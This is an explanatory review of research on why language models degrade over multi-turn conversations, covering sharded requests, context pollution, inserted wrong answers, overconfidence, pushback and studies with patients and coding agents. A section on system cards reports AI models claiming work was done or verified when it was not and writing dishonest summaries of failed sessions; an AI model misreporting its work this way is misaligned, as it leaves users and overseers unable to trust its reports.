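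The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy on three of the tests. Each kind of change happened twice, so the last row, which combines all three kinds, has six changes.

| Changes during the conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99% | 80% | 65% |
| Two additions | 96% | 76% | 46% |
| Two revisions | 97% | 77% | 61% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% |
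| All six | 80.5% | 71% | 57% |

Switching tasks reduced performance the most on maths and database queries. On web research, adding information alone lowered accuracy by 19 points. Of the three changes, adding information is the closest to the original sharded test, so gradual requests can still cause large losses in newer models. The exact differences are somewhat uncertain, because there were only 100 questions and the all-six result on web research is better than the additions-only result, which is hard to explain.

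A fourth test, on repairing software, gave mixed results. DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 76 percent of the problems with or without the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86 to 84 percent. Three other models fell to zero. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT-5.1, used all 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly to search files. The drops to zero may have more to do with how the models used their tool calls than with whether they followed the user.

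In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) focused on information that no longer applies. Their simulated user gave details and later replaced them, or added conditions and later withdrew them. The team used a false condition only if following it would make the final answer wrong. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully completed 58 to 64 percent of the tasks when they got the final request in one message, but only 18 to 26 percent in the hardest conversations.

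Those conversations were long, so the team checked whether length had lowered the scores. In the control, the user gave the final request in the first message and then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message, while conversations of the same length with changes scored 0.47. Length alone therefore lowered scores only slightly. But the control gives all the information at the start, so it doesn't test what happens when a user reveals a stable request gradually.

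### Misunderstanding or lack of ability

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. Laban and colleagues treat early assumptions as a fault, but Liu and colleagues regard them as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies.

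Liu and colleagues claim that a conversation hardly affects how well a model carries out a clear intention, and that the difficulty is inferring that intention. When users leave things out, the model guesses what an average user would mean. This is the same kind of average as the one over a missing detail in the snowball problem, except that here the missing detail is the user's intention. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't remove the need to guess, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

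The test of this idea used a second model, called a mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The answering model works from that request. Another model wrote general rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks.

GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 percent on complete instructions, 48.5 percent when the instructions were split across turns, and 72.6 percent when they were split and the mediator was used. (The paper gives the first average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.) DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94.7 percent on complete instructions, and the mediator raised its score on split instructions from 60.8 to 81.9 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the mediator added 20 points, compared with 3 for a memory tool and about 1 for a plain summary of the conversation.

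This is good evidence that models fail to work out the final request from the conversation, and that better interpretation can recover much of the loss. But it is poor evidence that the conversation lacks the necessary information, since the user has revealed every shard by the last turn. In the original experiment, models that received the same shards in one message kept 95.1 percent of their full performance. The mediator's rules were general and didn't contain the missing facts, so it also had to find the request in the conversation.

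The argument about missing information works better before the last turn. After Jay's fourth message, no mediator could discover the melting from the conversation.

The claim that training can't help also looks too strong. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li (2026) rewarded models both for correct answers and for holding back when they couldn't yet answer. Performance on sharded tasks rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent. Liu and colleagues support their claim by citing a loss of about 60 percent across models of different sizes in the original study, but those models kept about 60 percent of their performance and lost about 40 percent. Gemma-4-31B's tiny average loss in the retrieval study also suggests that the size of the drop isn't fixed, though the tasks there were different.

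The theory also holds that people express themselves differently and that a mediator can learn a particular user's habits. The experiment couldn't test this because it didn't include users with different habits. One of the mediator's rules was to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the model's replies. That rule would help with almost any user, and some of the improvement may have come from removing the model's earlier guesses.

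Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted during the maths conversations, which is a more direct test of whether it misunderstood the request. It was right 98 percent of the time after two additions, 96 percent after two revisions and 82 percent after two switches. Its accuracy on the problems themselves was 97, 96.5 and 87 percent. Both accuracy rates fall mainly when the user switches tasks, as one would expect if misunderstanding were the main cause of the errors.

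Supplying the correct interpretation only partly solves the problem. When GPT-5.5 received a restatement of the full current request at every turn, its accuracy on database queries with two switches rose from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it reached with a single message. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap when they gave a model the true final request alongside the old conversation. Its average score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.78 for the request alone. Old material in the context apparently still affects the answer even when the context states exactly what the user wants.

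Whether to call a failure misunderstanding or lack of ability is partly a matter of wording, since working out what someone wants from a conversation is itself an ability. The distinction matters in practice because it affects what to fix. Restating the request clearly helps with misunderstanding, but the model may still follow its old answers or instructions the user has abandoned.

### What a simulated user leaves out

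All these experiments use simulated users. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of their conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulator or the scoring system disadvantaged the model in less than 2 percent of them. The simulation therefore nearly always worked as designed, but real users may behave differently.

Laban and colleagues think that losses are probably larger in real conversations than in their simulations. Their simulated user states the main goal in the first message, keeps supplying relevant information and never gives up, so the model always has what it needs by the end. They cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34 percent of the time. In the other conversations, even a model that combined every message perfectly would have had an incomplete request.

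Real users can also make the task easier. A person who reads "3 hours" may notice the mistake and reply, "No, you forgot that they melt." The simulated user usually just supplies the next fact, and corrections were rare in the inspected conversations. Liu and colleagues argue that a model may take a message that doesn't correct it as approval of its earlier assumptions. Real users may also put most of the important details in their first message, although the test with two messages suggests that this wouldn't remove the problem entirely.

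The way a simulated user delivers information can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5 to 69.6 percent on school maths when the instruction arrived in shards. In Tack and colleagues' study, the slightly older GPT-5.1 fell only from 98 to 97 percent on problems from the same collection when the user spread each problem over three turns and introduced new facts with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The user in Liu and colleagues' study gave the information in more and smaller pieces. The studies also used different samples and may have differed in how much reasoning the models did, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by giving one model the same shards with and without a phrase that marks each new fact as something the user forgot.

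## How a model's earlier replies affect its later ones

A premature answer stays in the context, so the model reads it along with the user's messages when it writes later replies. Experiments that remove or change earlier replies show that these replies can cause later mistakes, but also that they often help and that many make no difference to the final answer.

### How a guess becomes context

In the snowball problem, the process has four steps:

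1. After the user's fourth message, the model silently assumes that nothing else matters and replies, "It will take 3 hours."
2. The chat software adds this reply to the conversation, with a label showing that the model wrote it.
3. The user mentions the melting.
4. The model reads all five messages and its own replies, and assigns probabilities to the next tokens on the basis of all of them.

If u stands for the user's messages and a for the model's replies, the model draws its fifth reply from

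p(a₅ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃, a₃, u₄, a₄, u₅)

The right answer depends only on the user's messages, because the model's replies contain no facts about Jay that the user didn't supply. If the chance that nothing else mattered was 0.6 before the model wrote "3 hours", it was still 0.6 afterwards. A model that becomes more confident because "3 hours" is now in the context is counting the same evidence twice.

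Earlier replies can still be useful, for example when they contain a long calculation that the model can reuse or a draft that the user wants to change. But the context doesn't mark which parts of a reply were guesses. Models may also tend to stay consistent with what they have already written because, in most of the text they learned from, later statements agree with earlier ones.

The same thing can happen within a single reply, since each token depends on the ones before it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. In an invented example, a model that has said 97 isn't a prime number might add that 97 is 7 × 14. When the team asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own mistakes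 and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. Many of the false explanations therefore came from the models supporting an answer they had already given, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

To test whether earlier replies cause later errors, researchers have to change the replies and keep the user's messages the same. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues did this with 2,973 completed sharded conversations. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its last reply again.

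Removing the five models' earlier replies raised their average score from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. The models had lost an average of about 19 points when their instructions arrived in pieces, so this recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

This average is small because large changes in both directions partly cancelled out. On the four tasks with only right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 percent) into failures. Because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with, the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations. Some conversations would probably have changed in either direction if the model had simply answered again, so both percentages may overstate how often the earlier replies decided the outcome.

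The effect also depended on the task and the model. Scores rose by 22.3 points on app commands, where all five models improved, but fell by 13.3 points on Python functions. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across the six tasks, while the other four models gained. Draft code may contain work that a model can reuse, which would explain the fall on Python. The replacement could also lower scores if seeing four replies of "Acknowledged" makes a model more likely to give the same reply again.

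Replacing the replies made the conversations shorter, which might have helped regardless of what the replies said. Li and colleagues tested this on 264 conversations from a sample they had fixed in advance. They replaced each reply either with a single "Acknowledged" or with "Acknowledged" repeated to match the reply's word count. The gains were almost identical, at 6.9 and 6.8 points respectively, so the benefit came from removing what the replies said. However, they matched the number of words rather than tokens, so the amount of text the model processed still differed somewhat from the original.

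### Changing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues then ran tests on 237 conversations that had gone badly. In each test, they replaced a single reply and let the model write all the later ones again, in response to the same user messages. A conversation had gone badly if the model had succeeded with the complete instruction but failed with the sharded one or, on graded tasks, if its score had fallen by at least 10 points.

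In 63.7 percent of these conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the final score. On the right-or-wrong tasks, a single replacement turned failure into success in 48.4 percent of conversations.

These figures don't mean that one bad reply ruined most of the conversations, because the team could try about six replies per conversation, and a conversation that has already failed has little or no room to get worse. If every new attempt had a 10 percent chance of succeeding by luck, 47 percent of failed conversations would succeed at least once in six attempts. Luck does play a part, even on the least random setting. When the team ran the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations twice more, the three runs didn't all have the same kind of effect in 28 percent of cases.

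An *unedited replay*, in which the model writes its later replies again with the original reply still in place, helps to separate the effect of an edit from chance. The team ran unedited replays of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and compared them with the edited versions. Editing one reply raised the score by an average of 8.5 points more than replaying the conversation unedited. Of the 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference.

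Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised scores by 35.8 points compared with rerunning the last reply with nothing edited. This is good evidence that earlier replies cause some failures. The team chose these 40 conversations because they had gone badly, and all of them came from one model, so the result is consistent with the average gain of 2.7 points.

Replacing an early reply helped only slightly more than replacing a late one. Two-thirds of the conversations that an edit could improve had more than one reply whose replacement helped. In Jay's case, removing "3 hours" might not be enough if a later reply repeats the figure.

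Keeping the user's messages fixed makes the comparison fair, but it also means the experiment can't measure how the model's replies change what the user says next. If the model had asked "Do any of them melt?" instead of answering "3 hours", a person would have replied differently.

### What carries over in real chats

Sharded conversations are artificial, so *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models wrote new answers to the users' messages with different versions of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged which answers were better. Its judgments of quality agreed with one researcher's in 74 of 80 cases.

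Replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Removing the replies completely lowered quality modestly, and also removing the user's earlier messages lowered it substantially. Models often didn't need their earlier replies, partly because 36 percent of users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own. On sharded maths problems, where the replies were more likely to contain premature answers, removing them recovered some of the lost accuracy.

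A summary of the conversation can help by noting that a question has been answered while leaving out the details. In one chat about a method for training neural networks, a user asked why a certain division helps and then about its side effects. The model mostly answered the first question again when it had the full history, but addressed the second when it had the summary instead.

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for when something in an earlier reply wrongly affects a later one. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting that suited UMAP, which caused a bug in the new code. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3 percent. These replies came from 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind, the model followed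 an earlier assumption or plan despite the user's new instruction.

The team then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the polluted replies. The judge found no pollution in the new replies. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the test partly guaranteed the result, because a false fact can't carry over from a reply that no longer contains it. The team also compared the new replies with the original ones rather than with a rerun on the unchanged history, so some faults might have disappeared by chance.

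### Repeated wrong answers

If a model gives a wrong answer and the user doesn't correct it, the model may repeat it, and each repetition adds another copy to the context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such copies by inserting wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them. They use "pigeonholing" to describe how an answer in the context narrows what the model says next.

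GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on average 37 percent less accurate on geometry problems when the context contained mistakes presented as their own. The accuracy of smaller open models fell by 10 to 42 percent after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62 percent after five, depending on the model.

The models often repeated the inserted wrong answer. On hard science questions with four options, a wrong answer picked at random would match the inserted one a third of the time. When Gemma 2 9B answered wrongly, it gave the inserted answer 70 percent of the time after two inserted mistakes and 99 percent of the time after ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 64 to 77 percent. The team chose the inserted answers at random from the wrong options, so the models weren't just returning to mistakes they would have made anyway. A model's accuracy on a question without the inserted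 mistakes was also a poor predictor of its accuracy with them.

Nam and colleagues also asked each question 50 times and measured the spread of the answers with entropy, which ranges from 0 bits when all the answers agree to 2 bits when they split evenly among the four options.

| Model | No inserted answers | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0 |
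| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

By this measure, the models became more confident as wrong answers accumulated. A user who checked an answer by asking for it again in the same conversation could be misled, because the new answer would match the earlier ones partly by copying them. The models didn't state their confidence, so the test doesn't show whether their wording would also have become firmer.

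Models copy more than their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts at an open-ended question, but only about 8 when the context contained five copies of one of its replies. This suggests that models generally tend to continue a pattern.

The setup exaggerates the pattern, though. The simulated user asked the same question up to ten times and received the same answer each time, which seldom happens in real conversations. A model might reasonably take the repetition as a sign to keep giving that answer. In the snowball problem, by contrast, each new message adds a fact, and the wrong answer would usually appear with different wording or a different calculation.

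Nam and colleagues reduced the effect by adding false answers to the training conversations and rewarding the model for answering correctly anyway. With three false answers inserted, Qwen2.5 3B scored 69 percent on questions about people's thoughts and feelings, compared with 48.5 percent after ordinary training with the same kind of reward. But this training didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several live attempts, which also requires being able to find the right answer.

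### Holding on to an answer

A model can keep an early answer because the evidence still supports it, or because the answer is already in the conversation. To separate these two causes, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London gave models a choice of two latitudes for a city (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025). They recorded each model's choice and the probability the model assigned to it, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx".

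The second prompt could also include advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could choose when it agreed or disagreed. They ran their main tests on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, after adjusting its probabilities to improve their calibration.

| Gemma 3 12B | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
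|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Overconfidence with no advice | 0 points | 21 points |

With no advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also made it overconfident by 21 points, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. This is the double counting one would expect from the snowball example.

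Kumaran and colleagues then tested several explanations, including that the model simply copied its first answer. If so, it should have kept an obviously wrong one. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right on its own, and inserted the wrong answer as its first reply. The model changed the inserted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the prompt showed its real answer. Pure copying can't explain this difference, but the model still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

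The team also tested whether the effect occurred because anything in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. They made up cities and put all their latitudes in the context. The model still changed its answer much less often when that answer was visible (17 percent of the time) than when it was hidden (33 percent).

Gemma's behavior did depend on who was said to have given the first answer. When the prompt attributed it to a different model, Gemma changed it about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open models, which assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The models were less overconfident when the request for a confidence rating presented their answer as the user's. Confidence therefore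 seems to depend on the label that chat software attaches to each reply as well as on what the reply says.

### Giving way under pushback

The same models can also abandon an answer too readily. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from the model, opposing advice lowered its confidence in that answer by 2.58 times the right amount, while supporting advice raised it by only about 1.1 times.

Suppose a model is 80 percent confident, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The odds in favour of the model's answer start at 4 to 1. The disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, which leaves 12 to 7, or 63 percent. The model should lose 17 percentage points of confidence and keep its answer. If it loses 2.58 times as much, its confidence falls to about 37 percent and it switches.

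When Gemma's first answer was hidden and its confidence in that answer was below 77 percent, it usually switched to the adviser's answer. It did so even if the prompt said that the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two options.

The two tendencies can therefore exist in one model. Gemma was more likely to keep its answer when it was shown that answer and more likely to change it when the answer was opposed, and the result depended on which effect was stronger. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. None of these tests covered cases like the melting, where the user mentions a new fact that makes the old answer wrong but doesn't object to the answer.

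Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how models respond to common kinds of user pushback. Five models answered about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of them unanswerable. A simulated user then asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The suggested answer was always wrong on the answerable problems.

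GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 mostly kept their answers. On the answerable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99 percent of its right answers, but also 72 to 73 percent of its wrong ones. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output changed its answers much more often. It corrected 62 to 70 percent of its wrong answers, but after "Are you sure?" it kept only 57 percent of its right ones.

Changing answers that readily is harmful when most of them are right. The DeepSeek-trained model initially solved 95 percent of the answerable problems. Out of 1,000 such problems, asking "Are you sure?" would lead it to correct about 33 wrong answers and abandon about 410 right ones. The same habit helped on the unanswerable problems, where the model didn't have enough information, and further questioning raised its average from 18 percent correct to 54 percent.

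Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98 percent of its right answers on answerable problems, but when the user suggested 36, it gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable ones. A user's guess may have more influence when the context doesn't settle the question, because nothing in the problem contradicts it. But the simulated user suggested the same number every time, and a less plausible one might have had less effect.

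Whether a model changes its answer after "Are you sure?" is thus weak evidence about whether the first answer was right, unless the user knows how that model tends to behave. The question adds no information about the problem. Telling the model about the melting does add information, which gives it a reason to revise its answer regardless of how readily it backs down when questioned.

### Whether length alone does harm

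Long conversations give a model more chances to repeat a mistake, but length itself doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". The earlier turns contained neutral confirmations, related material, confusing made-up terms, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer.

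When the earlier turns were neutral, accuracy rose with conversation length in all three models. For two of them, a short neutral conversation lowered accuracy compared with asking immediately, but a longer one lowered it less. DeepSeek 7B got only 14 percent right when asked immediately, so its large improvement may reflect its difficulty with the original question format more than any benefit of long conversations.

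As misleading turns accumulated, Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often. Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek 7B said it more often as the conversation grew, without becoming less accurate. The dangerous combination of more errors and fewer admissions of doubt therefore depended on both the model and the content of the conversation.

Li and colleagues' test with repeated filler also suggests that length alone does little harm. So does the control in *When Users Change Their Minds*, where messages confirming an unchanged request lowered scores only slightly. All these conversations were short compared with a context window of a million tokens, so they don't rule out harm from length in very long sessions, where a model may fail to find a detail in so much text.

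A model's confidence can also stay high over several turns when there is good reason for it to fall. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models take part in 60 three-round debates. After every round, each side privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side could win, so if both gave themselves a 75 percent chance, at least one was overconfident. Both sides expected to win, even after reading each other's arguments. However, having to defend one side may encourage more confidence than an ordinary conversation would.

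## Evidence from work with people: medicine, programming and personal disputes

In most of the experiments on long conversations, a language model played the user. It had the complete request and eventually revealed all of it. Real people may not know which details matter, and they have to decide whether to believe the reply.

The source of a missing detail depends on the subject. A patient usually knows when a headache started but may not think to mention it. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs for a developer, can often find a missing detail by running a test. In a quarrel, the other person may be the only one who knows the missing detail.

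### Patients who leave out symptoms

The best evidence from real users is a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 UK adults act as patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

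Participants read a scenario, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which can search the web) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when they received the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so at most 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

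The transcripts show where the relevant conditions were lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations on average. About 26 points of the loss therefore came from conversations in which the model never named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more came from people leaving the relevant conditions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. People listed an average of 1.3 in their final answers, of which 39 percent were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

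Only the first part of the loss could come from the models having too little context. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in 7 of those 16, on their own or because the model asked. In the other 9, the model never got more information. One user whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With so few transcripts, the true share of conversations in which the model never gets the missing information could be from about 17 to 48 percent.

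The researchers didn't count how often a model gave a firm answer too soon. Some of the loss may also come from the questions people asked. The researchers asked the models for all the relevant conditions, whereas some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which a model can answer reasonably without naming the right condition.

One pair of conversations comes close to showing confident assertion from limited context. Two people worked from a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told the second person to seek emergency care and the first to lie down in a dark room.

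Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages. But sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleeding, so the first conversation was also missing context, and GPT-4o gave reassuring advice without asking for it. GPT-4o should have been more cautious even with the incomplete message, because those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis.

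The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to people's scores. These results support what Laban and colleagues expected, at least in medicine: simulated users understate the losses in real conversations. However, the human participants were also acting. They had their symptoms in writing, mixed with irrelevant details, and weren't in pain or afraid. The trial also used models from 2024, which are now old.

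### How often chatbots ask

Doctors interview patients partly because patients may not know which symptoms matter. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots do something similar. They used logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. GPT-4o mini labelled what each message did. The chatbots clarified something in 2 percent of their turns, and users did so in 6 percent of theirs.

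According to the paper's summary, the models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. That compares the models with their users, who have a different role. The team also analysed MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant and helps someone with tasks such as booking a hotel. Like the models, those human assistants clarified in 2 percent of their turns.

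Follow-up questions, which ask for more information without suggesting that anything was unclear, show a clearer difference. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did, but in MultiWOZ the users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. "Which part of town?" could count as a follow-up even though it asks for a missing detail, and the researchers who checked the labels often disagreed at first about which type a question was. The low clarification rate for human assistants may therefore leave out many useful questions. The tasks also explain some of the difference, since booking a hotel requires a date, while a chatbot can write a story from almost any request.

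Chatbots often wrote more instead of asking questions. In 45 percent of their turns, they went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. Writing more can be a sensible response to a missing detail if the extra text covers the alternatives, such as the rules in all four nations of the UK, but it doesn't help if the text elaborates on a single guess.

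Early misunderstandings also tended to recur. In WildChat, about 12 percent of users' opening turns showed signs of a misunderstanding, such as a correction or a rephrased request. After such a turn, the next one showed the same signs 30 percent of the time. This is consistent with early guesses affecting later replies, but a difficult request could cause repeated misunderstandings even if the model never guessed. The logs also mix complete and incomplete requests, so a low rate of questions doesn't show how many necessary questions the chatbots failed to ask.

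### Coding agents with incomplete requests

Programming experiments can measure those omissions, because researchers can remove details from a request and see whether the agent asks for them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each, leaving out details such as code samples and error messages. Agents received either the full report or the short one, and could question a simulated user who had the full version.

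The team also varied the instructions. They told the agent in the neutral version that it could ask questions if anything was unclear, and in the strongest version that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Didn't ask about a short report (neutral) | Asked about a full report (neutral) | Didn't ask about a short report (strongest) | Asked about a full report (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
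| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both tasks when given the strongest instruction. Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked.

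An agent that doesn't ask may still find the missing detail in the code or guess it correctly. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, which could penalise an agent that examined the code first. But the missing details mattered. All six agents solved significantly more of the problems in the short reports when the researchers required them to ask than they had without asking. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its performance on full reports, and Llama reached 54 percent.

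This is the most direct evidence here that models proceed without context they need, although it shows what an agent does rather than how confidently the agent describes its work. The short reports also contained less technical detail than real developers' incomplete reports usually do, so the gaps should have been unusually easy to notice.

A wrong guess does more damage in a large project, because the design, the code and the tests may all depend on it. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 341 projects to build games, small apps and websites, with simulated users who imitated three styles of behaviour from logs of real developers. Clarifying the request before writing code improved both the written requirements and the software. But models that were better at drawing out information didn't always write better requirements. In the medical trial,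 too, the right information could come up in the conversation without reaching the final result.

Real requests may give an agent little sign that information is missing. *RealSWE* (2026) analysed 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that the most common style was a casual command that sounded certain. A developer can be certain about wanting a login page without saying who should be able to log in. The developers had all chosen to make their logs public, so they may not be typical.

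*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 sessions, including the agents' file edits and commands. Researchers could use logs like these to count unsupported guesses in real work directly, by picking out requests that lacked an important detail and checking whether the agent looked for it, asked about it or assumed it.

### Checks an agent could have run

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on pre-release testing, covers a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version inside the company. Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for clear mistakes. In 41 cases (4.6 percent), the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 (1.8 percent) it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. The true rates may be higher, because the search could easily miss a wrong claim that nobody questioned.

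In one case, an engineer released a software change and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude reported that the release looked healthy, with no increase in errors, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type built up under different names. After the engineer noticed a problem, Claude's first count of the affected requests was about 20 times too low. Claude also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off more than three minutes before the change took effect.

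This is an example of confident assertion from limited context. The search results supported only "no errors of this type so far", but Claude drew a conclusion about the whole release. Unlike the melting in the snowball problem, the missing information was available without asking anyone, because Claude could have searched for other errors and compared two timestamps.

A different fault appeared when Claude rebuilt a workflow for reporting revenue. It told the user it had verified the result "end-to-end", but it had only run checks that didn't execute the workflow. The user ran it and immediately got an error. Claude's claim of verification was a hallucination, like the claim to have reviewed an unopened contract.

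Several other measurements cover only part of the failure:

- In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This concerns the mismatch between stated and internal confidence, whatever caused the uncertainty.
- *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives it 93.8 percent on a test of hallucination when context is missing. The best earlier Claude model scored 80.8 percent.
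- In a test that asked models to summarise coding sessions with failed tests and unfinished features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6 percent, according to Digital Applied (2026). The evidence of failure was in the session, so this test measures honesty about known problems.

A new model can also carry less risk from missing context but more from missing knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But when asked factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers, as well as more right ones.

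### Disputes told by one side

Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot usually gives only one side. Suppose Anna writes that her flatmate Ben refuses to pay his share of the electricity bill, but doesn't mention that Ben has been paying for the internet. If the model replies that Ben is in the wrong, that may be only because it lacks his side of the story. It may also be favouring Anna because she is the one asking, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

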